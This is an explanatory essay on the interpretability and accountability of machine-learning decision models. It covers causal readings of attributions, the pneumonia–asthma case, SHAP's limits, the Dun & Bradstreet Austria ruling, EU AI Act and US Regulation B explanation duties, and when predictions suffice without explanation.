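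Equal outcomes can also hide unequal treatment. A lender might accept the same share of two groups by judging one on income and the other on postcode. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a way to look for this. Researchers train a second model to predict an applicant's group from the explanation of the decision. If the second model succeeds, the first may be using different reasoning for each group. But the second model may also succeed when the lender applies one rule to everyone, because applicants from different groups have different incomes or account histories, which make their explanations differ.

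Explanations can also help after an auditor has found a gap. The second lender's auditor knows that the model refuses too many good payers in group B, but not which features of their applications lead to the refusals. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues that group measures in general have this limitation, and proposes testing individual decisions to separate the influence of protected characteristics from that of merit. A lender legally required to give reasons for a refusal would need similar detail.

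How much people learn from reading a model depends on what they already know and how much of the model they can see. A specialist with the whole scorecard has a good chance of finding a problem like the employment penalty, just as researchers spotted the flat-price model's fault with bathrooms. A rejected applicant who has only an explanation of one decision is much less likely to find such a problem.

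## Does interpreting a model reveal causes?

The lender's scorecard subtracts 13 points if an applicant's accounts are less than 59 months old on average. A reader might have three different questions about this. Does the score depend on account age? Do people with newer accounts fall behind on payments more often? Would keeping the same accounts for longer make an applicant more likely to repay?

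A reader can answer the first question from the scorecard or any accurate explanation of it, and the second from records of past borrowers. The third is about what would happen if somebody changed something, which can't be determined from the model or the records alone. Years of managing credit may teach people to do it well, or people with steady incomes may tend to have older accounts.

Asking which input is most "important" can mean three different things. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, distinguish between how much an input changes the model's output, how much it adds to the model's accuracy, and how much the real outcome would change if someone changed the input, which is the only one of the three that is about causes.

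A *causal feature* is an input that changes the outcome when it is changed. A *proxy feature* is correlated with the outcome but does not cause it. In Zhao and Hastie's example, studying for longer raises a student's grade, so study time is a cause of grades. A teacher who sees only the grades can use them to estimate how long each student studied, but they are a proxy for study time because giving a student extra marks won't add to the hours.

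Ordinary training doesn't distinguish causes from proxies, because both improve predictions. But a proxy can stop predicting the outcome. Google Flu Trends estimated flu outbreaks from people's searches, and *Importance of Interpretability* recounts that the system missed many outbreaks when the searches changed. People can also change a proxy deliberately to get a better decision.

### Asthma and pneumonia

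*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project, involving several institutions, that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records, they ranked a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

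The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. These patients did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have withheld the treatment that kept these patients' risk low.

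The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew of ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatics. They still rejected the networks, because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care that made them look safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression. It had also linked asthma to lower risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

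Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, all of which doctors can inspect on graphs. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and two less readable methods. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the original project had not recognised these two effects as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and proposed removing or redrawing the curves if further investigation confirmed it.

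The readable model showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but it couldn't show why, since none of its 46 inputs recorded intensive care. A reader had to know that asthma makes pneumonia worse to recognize that the pattern was dangerous, and had to know how hospitals treated asthmatics to explain it. A reader without this knowledge might have concluded that asthma protects people.

Even experts can't always explain the patterns they see in a model. The new model's predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the first jump might reflect changes in activity or health insurance after retirement. The second might occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of training.

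A test score would not have revealed the asthma problem, because the held-out patients had received the same kind of care as the patients in the training data. Suppose 5% of asthmatics died with intensive care, but 25% would have died without it. A model that gives them a 5% risk is correct for the held-out records. If its developers raise the figure to 25%, to warn doctors of the risk of sending asthmatics home, the model becomes safer to use, but its average squared error on these patients rises from 0.0475 to 0.0875. Researchers could not ethically have denied asthmatics intensive care to collect records that would reveal the error.

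### A weight that changes sign

These invented figures show how the weight on flu vaccination in Lipton's example can change sign when the other inputs change:

| Group | Vaccinated people who caught flu | Unvaccinated people who caught flu |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

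A model whose only input is vaccination status will give vaccination a positive weight, because vaccinated people caught flu more often. If the model also includes age, the weight becomes negative, because vaccination halves the flu rate in both age groups. Older people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, so the vaccine looks harmful when age is missing.

Both models describe the records correctly. The first gives the better forecast to anyone who knows only a person's vaccination status. Someone deciding whether to get vaccinated needs the second, but can't learn that by studying the first, however simple it is.

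Adding inputs doesn't always make a model reflect causes more accurately. Suppose the vaccine works entirely by raising antibody levels, and the developers add those levels to the model. The weight on vaccination would fall to about zero, even though the vaccine still prevents flu, because the antibody levels already include all the information that vaccination adds to the forecast. To choose the right inputs, the developers need to know that age comes before vaccination and antibodies come after it, and they can't learn this from the model.

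### Reading attributions as "what if" answers

With a complex model, people usually see feature attributions, such as the shares that SHAP assigns to the inputs, instead of weights. SHAP is *complete*, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output on some baseline, such as the training data. It is also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, an input's share depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, adds up the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the case, and has both properties.

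An input can have a positive share even when raising it would lower the output, and a share of zero even when changing it would raise the output. Suppose a credit model gives 0 points for two open accounts, 10 for four, 20 for six and 10 for eight, and that these four cases are equally common. The average is 10 points, so applicants with four or eight accounts get a share of zero. But an applicant with four could gain 10 points by opening two more, and an applicant with eight could gain 10 by closing two. An applicant with six accounts gets a share of +10, but would lose points by opening or closing two.

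Suppose the model instead gives 50 points for eight accounts. The average rises to 20, so the share for four accounts falls from zero to −10. If the model subtracts 30 points for eight accounts, the average is zero and the share becomes +10. The share changes because the model scores applicants with eight accounts differently, even though in all three versions the applicant with four accounts gains 10 points by opening two and loses 10 by closing two.

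Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this under three conditions:

1. The attribution method is complete and linear.
2. The baseline includes values of the input outside the range that the question is about.
3. The possible models include ones that behave in either of the ways being compared near this case, and can take simple shapes elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this.

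Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the case and any attribution, some possible model has both. Suppose someone uses the attribution alone to judge whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. The *sensitivity* and *specificity* of their method are its guaranteed success rates on models where the output would rise and on models where it would fall. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, the total for a coin toss.

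This worst-case result doesn't prove that attributions are useless for the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as taking the model's slope at the case, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

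The theorem doesn't apply to models known to be linear, for which attributions do recover the effect of changing an input. Anyone who can run a model can also measure this effect more directly by changing the input and looking at the new output. This can take many runs when the output may depend on many inputs together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs, assuming a limit on how sharply its output can change.

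But even a perfect answer about the output tells us only about the model. Running the credit model could confirm that two more accounts would add 10 points, but not that they would make the applicant more likely to repay. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists causal misreadings from published applied papers, including the claim that one input matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon".

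In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) measured how closely attributions match causal effects. They simulated 500 systems in each of eight settings, so they knew how changing each input would affect the outcome. The correlation between SHAP values and these true effects ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. In every setting, the plain correlation between each input and the outcome matched the true effects at least as closely as SHAP did.

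Attributions can also change when a model is retrained on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, which are closely correlated. Retraining it from a different random starting point can change which of the two SHAP ranks higher. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over many retrained models makes the ranking stable, but it is still a ranking of predictors rather than causes.

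### When a causal reading is defensible

A model can sometimes help estimate a causal effect. Zhao and Hastie start from the partial dependence plot, a common way to examine black-box models. To draw one, an analyst sets one input to the same value for everyone in the data, leaves the other inputs unchanged, averages the model's predictions, and then repeats this for other values.

In the flu example, half of the people are older. If everyone is vaccinated, the average predicted risk is half of 10% plus half of 2%, or 6%. If nobody is vaccinated, the average is half of 20% plus half of 4%, or 12%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl derived this same calculation to work out the effect of an intervention from records, without an experiment.

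The result is a causal effect only if three conditions hold. The model's predictions must be close to the true averages. The other inputs must account for every common cause of the input being studied and the outcome, as age does here. None of the other inputs may be a consequence of the input being studied, as antibodies would be. The last two conditions form Pearl's "back-door criterion", and checking them requires knowledge of the subject, usually in the form of a diagram of what causes what.

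None of these conditions requires a readable model. Analysts can draw the plot for a black box just by running it, but they need a good causal diagram to justify a causal reading of any model, even the simplest scorecard.

Zhao and Hastie tried the method on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. In the raw data, prices rise with distance from the city's employment centres, but with the other inputs held fixed they fall, mostly because of a premium on homes very close to the centres. The plots also show a drop in prices where air pollution is high, but Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution or something unmeasured causes it. On a dataset of 398 car models, different algorithms gave different directions for the effect of acceleration on fuel economy. Zhao and Hastie recommend using such plots to suggest hypotheses, which experiments or carefully designed studies can test.

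A partial dependence plot would not have solved the pneumonia problem. Asthma affects survival in two ways, by making pneumonia more dangerous and by getting patients into intensive care. Without a record of the care, the plot would combine the two effects, and might correctly show that asthmatics did better under the hospitals' existing practice. But the hospitals needed to know what would happen to asthmatics if they were sent home. To estimate that from records, they would have needed data on treatment and enough asthmatics who had not received intensive care.

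Some newer methods build causal assumptions into the attribution. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) requires the user to supply the causal structure. Its attributions matched true effects better than those of competing methods in a simulated benchmark. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the structure from the data.

Flaxman and colleagues' own method, FADO, needs no diagram. They trained a neural network on simulated datasets with known effects, so that it could estimate the effects in a new dataset directly. On the simulations described above, its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.79 to 0.98. On 124 real randomised trials, its estimates of the treatment's effect correlated with the trials' results at 0.85.

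FADO did worse on a marketing experiment that randomly sent some customers an email and recorded who visited a website. The researchers added a column that was the outcome plus some noise. Changing that column could not make anyone visit the site, but SHAP ranked it first. FADO also gave it a large effect and estimated the email's effect at about zero. When several causal structures could have produced the same data, FADO averages over them according to how common they were in its simulations. Its causal assumptions are therefore in the simulations, where a user may find them harder to check than in a diagram.

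### Umbrellas and rain dances

Some decisions don't depend on knowing causes. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella with someone who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The first person needs only a forecast, while the second needs to know whether dances cause rain.

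They express the difference in a formula. Let *X* be the decision, *Y* the outcome and *π* the payoff:

d*π*/d*X* = ∂*π*/∂*X* + (∂*π*/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*X*)

The first term is the direct value of the decision, which may depend on the outcome. An umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so estimating this term requires a prediction. The second term is the value of any change the decision makes to the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. This term is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the weather. The rain dance has no value apart from any rain it brings, so its first term is zero.

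Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation costs about $15,000 and takes months to recover from, so it does little good for patients who die within the year. They trained a model on 65,395 operations to predict who would die between one and twelve months afterwards. When they tested it on other patients, 43.5% of the 1% it rated most at risk died in that period, compared with about 4% of all patients. They estimated that giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

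A surgeon can use this forecast without knowing why a patient is likely to die. The example relies on some causal knowledge, since doctors already knew that the surgery relieves pain. The researchers also left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery might have caused, so they could treat the decision to operate as having no effect on how long the patient lives.

Sending a pneumonia patient home changes the patient's care, and so can change whether the patient dies. The pneumonia project was therefore not an umbrella problem, though it looked like one because the hospitals wanted to forecast deaths. For a health insurer that only wants to forecast deaths under existing care, the second term, which captures the decision's effect on the outcome, is zero. Caruana (2022) therefore considers the original model, including its asthma pattern, correct for insurers but in need of repair before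 doctors use it to decide on treatment.

A lender may need both a prediction and a causal estimate for the same applicant. To decide whether to offer a loan on fixed terms, it needs to predict repayment, and it can use a proxy as long as the proxy stays correlated with repayment. To set the interest rate, it also needs to know how much raising the payments would increase the risk of default.

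## Can someone be held to account for a decision no one can explain?

When a bank refuses someone a loan on a model's recommendation, somebody should have to answer for the refusal. It must be the bank, because nobody can fine a model or make it pay compensation.

Accountability means that one party has to answer to another for what it did, under some standard, and faces consequences if it fell short. A bank answers to its applicants, its regulators and the courts, and the standard may be its own lending policy or a law against discrimination. For this to work, the bank needs records of what it did and reasons for doing it, and the applicant needs a chance to contest the decision and a remedy if the complaint succeeds.

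Keeping records doesn't depend on understanding the model. The bank can store the inputs, the output and the version of the model it used without knowing how the model works. Many remedies don't depend on it either, because the bank can correct a wrong input and run the model again. For the rest, it depends on the complaint:

| The applicant's complaint | How to settle it | Must anyone understand the model? |
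|---|---|---|
| The bank had wrong information about me | Compare the inputs with the facts | No, but the applicant must learn which inputs the bank used |
| The bank didn't apply its usual model | Rerun the stored model on the stored inputs | No |
| The model refuses more good payers in my group | Count past decisions and repayments | No, except to find the cause |
| The model penalises something it shouldn't | Find out what it penalises and ask the bank to justify this | Yes, at least that much of it |
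| I would have repaid | Nobody can, because the bank never made the loan | Understanding doesn't help |

Suppose a bank's model penalises applicants for having a second debtor, an absurd pattern that Bücker and colleagues warned about. The bank's information may be correct, the model may have run properly, and all groups may fare equally well. An applicant can object to the penalty only if somebody finds it.

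Even then, an applicant can't tell from a technical explanation whether the decision was wrong. The explanation might show that the second debtor took 13 points off the applicant's score, and an equally accurate explanation might show that missed payments took 13 points off another applicant's. The explanations look alike, although the first penalty is absurd and the second is sensible. To tell the penalties apart, people need a standard for what may count against an applicant, which the model doesn't contain.

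### Procedure and testing

Some researchers think a decision-maker can be accountable without explaining individual decisions. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing a model's code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They wanted decision-makers to prove *procedural regularity*, meaning roughly that they fixed the rule before they knew whom it would affect and applied the same rule to everyone.

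A lender could prove this and still keep its model secret. Before taking applications, it would publish a *commitment*, a string of characters computed from the model. The string reveals nothing about the model, but the lender cannot later produce a different model that matches it. With each decision, the lender would send a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that the committed model gives this output for the applicant's data. The applicant could check the proof by computer without learning anything else about the model.

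Such a proof would settle the complaint that the bank had made an exception to its rules for somebody. In principle it works for a neural network as well as for a scorecard, although a large model needs much more computation. But a lender could also use it with a bad rule, by committing to the model that penalises second debtors and proving that it had penalised all of them alike. The same techniques can show that a model has a particular property, such as ignoring a certain input, but somebody must first think of the property and define it precisely, so the incompleteness problem remains.

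Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and can often pursue those goals directly. For example, a good test record can justify believing a model's output, and auditors can look for discrimination in the training data and the results.

The model's test record is a good answer to a regulator who asks why the bank uses it, but a weaker one to an applicant who was refused. If the model classifies 73% of cases correctly, the bank has shown that its decisions are usually right, but the applicant wants to know whether this one was and may have relevant information that the bank lacks. For example, an applicant whose file includes a debt run up by an identity thief has a strong objection, but may never raise it unless they learn that the debt counted against them.

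### Justifying the rule

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two problems that people often treat as one. A model is *inscrutable* if people cannot work out what rule it follows. It is *nonintuitive* if they can see the rule but not why it makes sense. An explanation of the model can help people understand the rule without helping them see why it makes sense.

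Anyone can see from the lender's scorecard that new accounts lower a score by 13 points, but an applicant may still ask why they should. The lender could reply that people with newer accounts fall behind on payments more often. The applicant could then ask whether the lender had noticed that this counts against recent immigrants, and whether it had tried leaving the input out. The scorecard doesn't contain the answer to either question. The lender can answer them only if its developers kept records of how they chose the data, the outcome to predict and the tests. Selbst and Barocas recommended examining this process as well as the model.

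Their proposal puts much of the burden on the people who built and chose the model, who can give reasons even when the model is a neural network. They can say why they predicted payments 90 days late rather than 30, or why they considered the error rate acceptable. This seems right but incomplete. It explains why neither a readable model nor a clean audit is enough, but developers cannot justify a penalty they don't know the model applies, so good records of the process don't remove the need to find out what the model does.

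### Are machines held to a higher standard?

Human decisions are hard to explain too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reviewed evidence that people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision. Judges and loan officers give their reasons in everyday terms, and nobody asks them to describe their brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues worried that some proposals for explainable AI demand more detail than we expect from people, perhaps because supporters of these proposals overestimate how transparent people are. They thought explanations of automated decisions should use the same everyday terms.

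One reply is that a person's reasons can be useful even if they don't describe what happened in the person's brain. A loan officer who tells one applicant that eight months in a job is too short has to treat the next such applicant the same way or explain the difference, and a manager can ask follow-up questions. A post-hoc explanation doesn't constrain a model in this way, so the model may accept the next applicant with eight months in a job for reasons the explanation left out. A model also repeats its mistakes at every branch, whereas someone wrongly refused by one officer may succeed with another officer at a different branch.

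Models are easier to test than loan officers in one respect, though. An auditor can rerun a model on the same application with one fact changed, but a loan officer would remember the first version.

Zerilli and colleagues have a strong case against demanding every detail of a model's calculations. Their case against demanding more evidence that a stated reason is the real one is weaker, because a bank that can test its model has less excuse for getting the reason wrong.

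### The refused phone contract

European law has reached a similar position. The main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the Court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found CK not creditworthy enough.

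The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision under Article 22 if the company receiving the score relies on it heavily. A credit agency can therefore owe an explanation for a phone company's refusal.

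The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the score it had given CK. The company challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy. It had told CK that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that she could not tell from this how the company had arrived at her score, and that the company had broken the law. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to do so because it considered that the company had already provided enough information, although the company had told CK nothing new since the judgment.

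CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what she was owed. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK had received on each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

To let CK check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

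On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. To contest the result effectively, she needed to understand which of her data the company had used and how. A company must provide this explanation even if its system is complex.

The Court held that handing over the algorithm would not meet the requirement, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far the result would have changed if the data had been different.

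Such a statement is easy to write for a scorecard. If an applicant scored 485 and needed 500, the bank could tell them that they would have scored 506 had they used 20% of their card limit instead of 70%. The applicant then knows which figure to check for mistakes and what to change before applying again. They still don't know whether the bank was right to count card use or to require 500 points.

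A company can produce the same kind of statement for a neural network that nobody understands, by running it on altered data. The ruling therefore doesn't seem to ban black boxes, although national courts may decide that a few altered cases don't amount to the "principles" of a complicated model. But a company can't offer a plausible explanation of a calculation it didn't use. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one CK had seen, the company has to explain how it reached the assessment it relied on.

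### Weighing trade secrets

The formula may have been valuable to Dun & Bradstreet because competitors didn't know it, and the expert's list of scores would have contained data about other people. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion, because somebody has to weigh the interests in each case. It set out how:

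1. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court.
2. The authority or court weighs the person's right to an explanation against the interests of the company and of anyone else concerned. Where possible, it should choose a form of disclosure that does not infringe those interests.
3. It then decides how much the person may see. This may be everything or only part, but the outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information at all.

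A company can therefore no longer end the matter by calling its model a trade secret. The authority can also compare the explanation with the real calculation, which a person in CK's position can rarely do. Its staff are bound by professional secrecy, so the company risks less by showing the model to them than to the public. But an official who could check a scorecard in an afternoon might need far more time and expertise to test a large neural network.

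The procedure is also slow. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes that the Court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. CK's case went back to Vienna more than five years after she won the judgment she was trying to enforce.

### The AI Act and changes to EU rules

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions, which leaves a large gap. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output from a high-risk AI system", and the Act lists judging individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 86 by having an officer approve what the model recommends. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

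Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may be of little use for some time. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change that date but postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. Until then, it is doubtful whether Article 86 covers any system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards.

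The amended Act exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply, unless the system's design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that keeps its old credit model might therefore never have to explain its decisions under Article 86, though the GDPR would still require it to explain fully automated refusals.

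In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft from the Council, which represents the member governments, appears to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The proposal belongs to the same package as the AI Act amendment, but Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the two halves had "diverged sharply" after negotiators provisionally agreed on the AI half. Unless legislators agree on the other half, the existing Article 22 stays in force.

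### American credit notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before anyone used neural networks to judge loans. The current requirement is in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

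The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires less than the European ruling. A lender must name the factors that actually affected its decision, even those whose connection to credit the applicant cannot see, such as "age of automobile". But it need not explain how or why a factor affected the decision, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

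Lenders may also choose between methods of selecting the reasons. They can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed, and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant loses 13 points for new accounts and 13 for high card use:

| Comparison group | Average for account age | Average for card use | Applicant's largest shortfall |
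|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −8 | 0 | Card use (13 points) |
| Applicants who just passed | −2 | −8 | Account age (11 points) |

Both methods are acceptable and give accurate answers. The scorecard has sixteen inputs but the notice lists about four reasons, so the choice of method can determine which factors the applicant hears about.

For a scorecard, an input's SHAP share is the applicant's points for that input minus the average points, so SHAP ranks the inputs in the same order as comparing the applicant with everyone else. A lender with a more complicated model can use SHAP to fill in the notice. But given what Bilodeau and colleagues proved about such methods, the applicant can't safely assume that changing a named factor would help.

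The CFPB used to give lenders more detailed advice about algorithms. In a 2022 circular, it said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that choosing reasons from the checklist on a sample form is enough only if those reasons are specific and were the principal ones. The lawyers Mogilnicki and Stein objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* (2023) that the second circular contradicted existing law and created uncertainty.

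The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It added that the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

Regulation B's notice requirement did not change, and its commentary still requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal. "The law is still the law," as Diane Thompson put it in the National Consumer Law Center's *New NCLC Article Analyzes Impact of the CFPB’s Withdrawal*, and companies that ignore it still risk private lawsuits. A lender that cannot find out why its neural network refused someone therefore has the same legal problem as before, but it has less official advice and probably less chance of facing a federal investigation.

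In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of them to the notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice that looked neutral could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. This weakens the case for relying on audits instead of explanations. An auditor can still count how many good payers a model refuses in each group, but a gap in those counts is no longer enough on its own to make a lender answerable under Regulation B.

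## When is a prediction enough without an explanation?

Doshi-Velez and Kim think that some systems need no explanation, such as those that choose online advertisements, sort post by postal code, or keep aircraft from colliding. An explanation is unnecessary, they say, when a bad result has no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and validated the system so thoroughly in real use that they trust it despite its occasional mistakes.

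The textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability* adds some everyday cases where a prediction is enough. A film recommender needs no explanation because a bad suggestion does little harm. Software that reads addresses on envelopes needs none either, because people have years of experience with it and don't hope to learn anything new about addresses from it. A man who predicts from Facebook data where his friends will go on holiday risks only a little embarrassment if he is wrong.

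A prediction is enough without an explanation if the model has been thoroughly validated or if little depends on its output. Only thorough validation could exempt collision avoidance, because a failure can kill everyone on board. Nobody has validated Mike's holiday guesser, so it is exempt only because so little depends on it. The address reader meets both conditions. A newly trained credit model meets neither, so its predictions need an explanation.

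Doshi-Velez and Kim also note that their three systems work without human intervention. This means nobody needs an explanation to decide whether to accept the model's advice. But automation alone can't exempt a system from the need for explanation, since the GDPR requires lenders to explain fully automated refusals.

### A fuller test

"No significant consequences" leaves open who might suffer them and over what period. "Well studied" leaves open whether anyone studied the conditions in which the model now works. A more usable test is that a prediction is enough on its own when five conditions hold:

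1. Errors are cheap, and people can reverse them.
2. Somebody sees the errors quickly.
3. The cases the model meets in use resemble the cases in its tests.
4. Nobody has a right to reasons.
5. The decision needs a forecast and not knowledge of causes.

Understanding a model's errors can prevent no more harm than those errors cause in total, so it matters less when the harm is small. It also matters less when someone can undo a mistake, because the only harm is then the delay and trouble of undoing it. A post office can redirect a letter that went to the wrong town, but a hospital that wrongly sends a pneumonia patient home may not be able to correct the mistake in time.

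Even small errors can do a lot of harm if a fault persists. The total harm is roughly the number of extra errors a day, times the harm from each, times the number of days before anyone notices. Locally Optimistic's *The Blacker the Box*, a blog post for data analysts, offers the rule that the faster the feedback on a model's accuracy, the blacker the box can be. An online shop can try several models on its live pages and keep whichever sells most, without understanding any of them. Feedback is much slower when predicting how much a customer will spend over a lifetime, and the business will probably have changed before anyone learns the answer. The post recommends building that forecast from separate estimates of how long customers stay, how often they order and how much they spend. An analyst can then explain where the forecast is likely to fail, whereas a black box may fail without anyone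 noticing until the company has acted on it.

Fast feedback also has to measure the right thing. A film service learns within minutes whether a customer started a film, but not whether they were glad they watched it.

Test results apply only to cases like the ones in the test. *Importance of Interpretability* describes an image classifier that learned to treat snow as a sign that a dog-like animal was a wolf. Such a model can score well if the test pictures show wolves in snow and huskies without it, then fail on huskies in snow. An explanation that highlighted the snow could reveal the problem before anyone used the model. A difference between the test cases and new ones matters less if errors do little harm and are quickly visible, because users will soon discover it.

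When someone is owed reasons for a decision, as a refused loan applicant is, better accuracy can't replace those reasons. People who post letters aren't owed a similar explanation of how a machine sorts their mail.

Some decisions need only a prediction. *When do we need interpretability?* (Peng, 2017) contrasts film recommendations, where it matters only whether the viewer likes the film, with research on air pollution and lung cancer, which may require a more interpretable model.

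A model that fails one of these conditions does not necessarily need an explanation. The best remedy for slow feedback may be a faster check, and the best way to learn about a cause may be an experiment. Collision avoidance fails the condition that errors do little harm, so it needs much stronger evidence from testing to compensate, as do some medical models.

### A million envelopes

The figures in this example are invented. A machine reads the addresses on 1,000,000 envelopes and misreads 5,000 of them (0.5%). Each misreading costs €1 in extra sorting and delay, so the total loss is €5,000.

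An explanation of the errors is worth paying for only if it lowers that sum by more than it costs. At €6,000 it would be a bad purchase even if it led to a fix for every error. If the machine reads a million envelopes every day, however, an investigation that costs €20,000 and eliminates one error in ten saves €500 a day and pays for itself in 40 days. It should still be compared with other ways of saving the same money, such as a better camera or more training examples, which may not require anyone to understand the model.

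Now suppose that all 5,000 errors are on envelopes addressed by people who learned to write in another country, and that these people address 20,000 of the million envelopes. The machine misreads a quarter of their envelopes. The total loss is still €5,000, but someone in this group who posts 20 letters a year can expect five misreadings a year, compared with one every ten years if the errors were spread evenly across all envelopes.

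The average loss is no longer enough to decide the question. €1 may be a reasonable estimate of the cost of an occasional delay, but a person whose post is regularly late may miss bills and appointments. Even if every misreading cost only €1, one group would still get much worse service than everyone else, and the total loss doesn't show whether that is acceptable.

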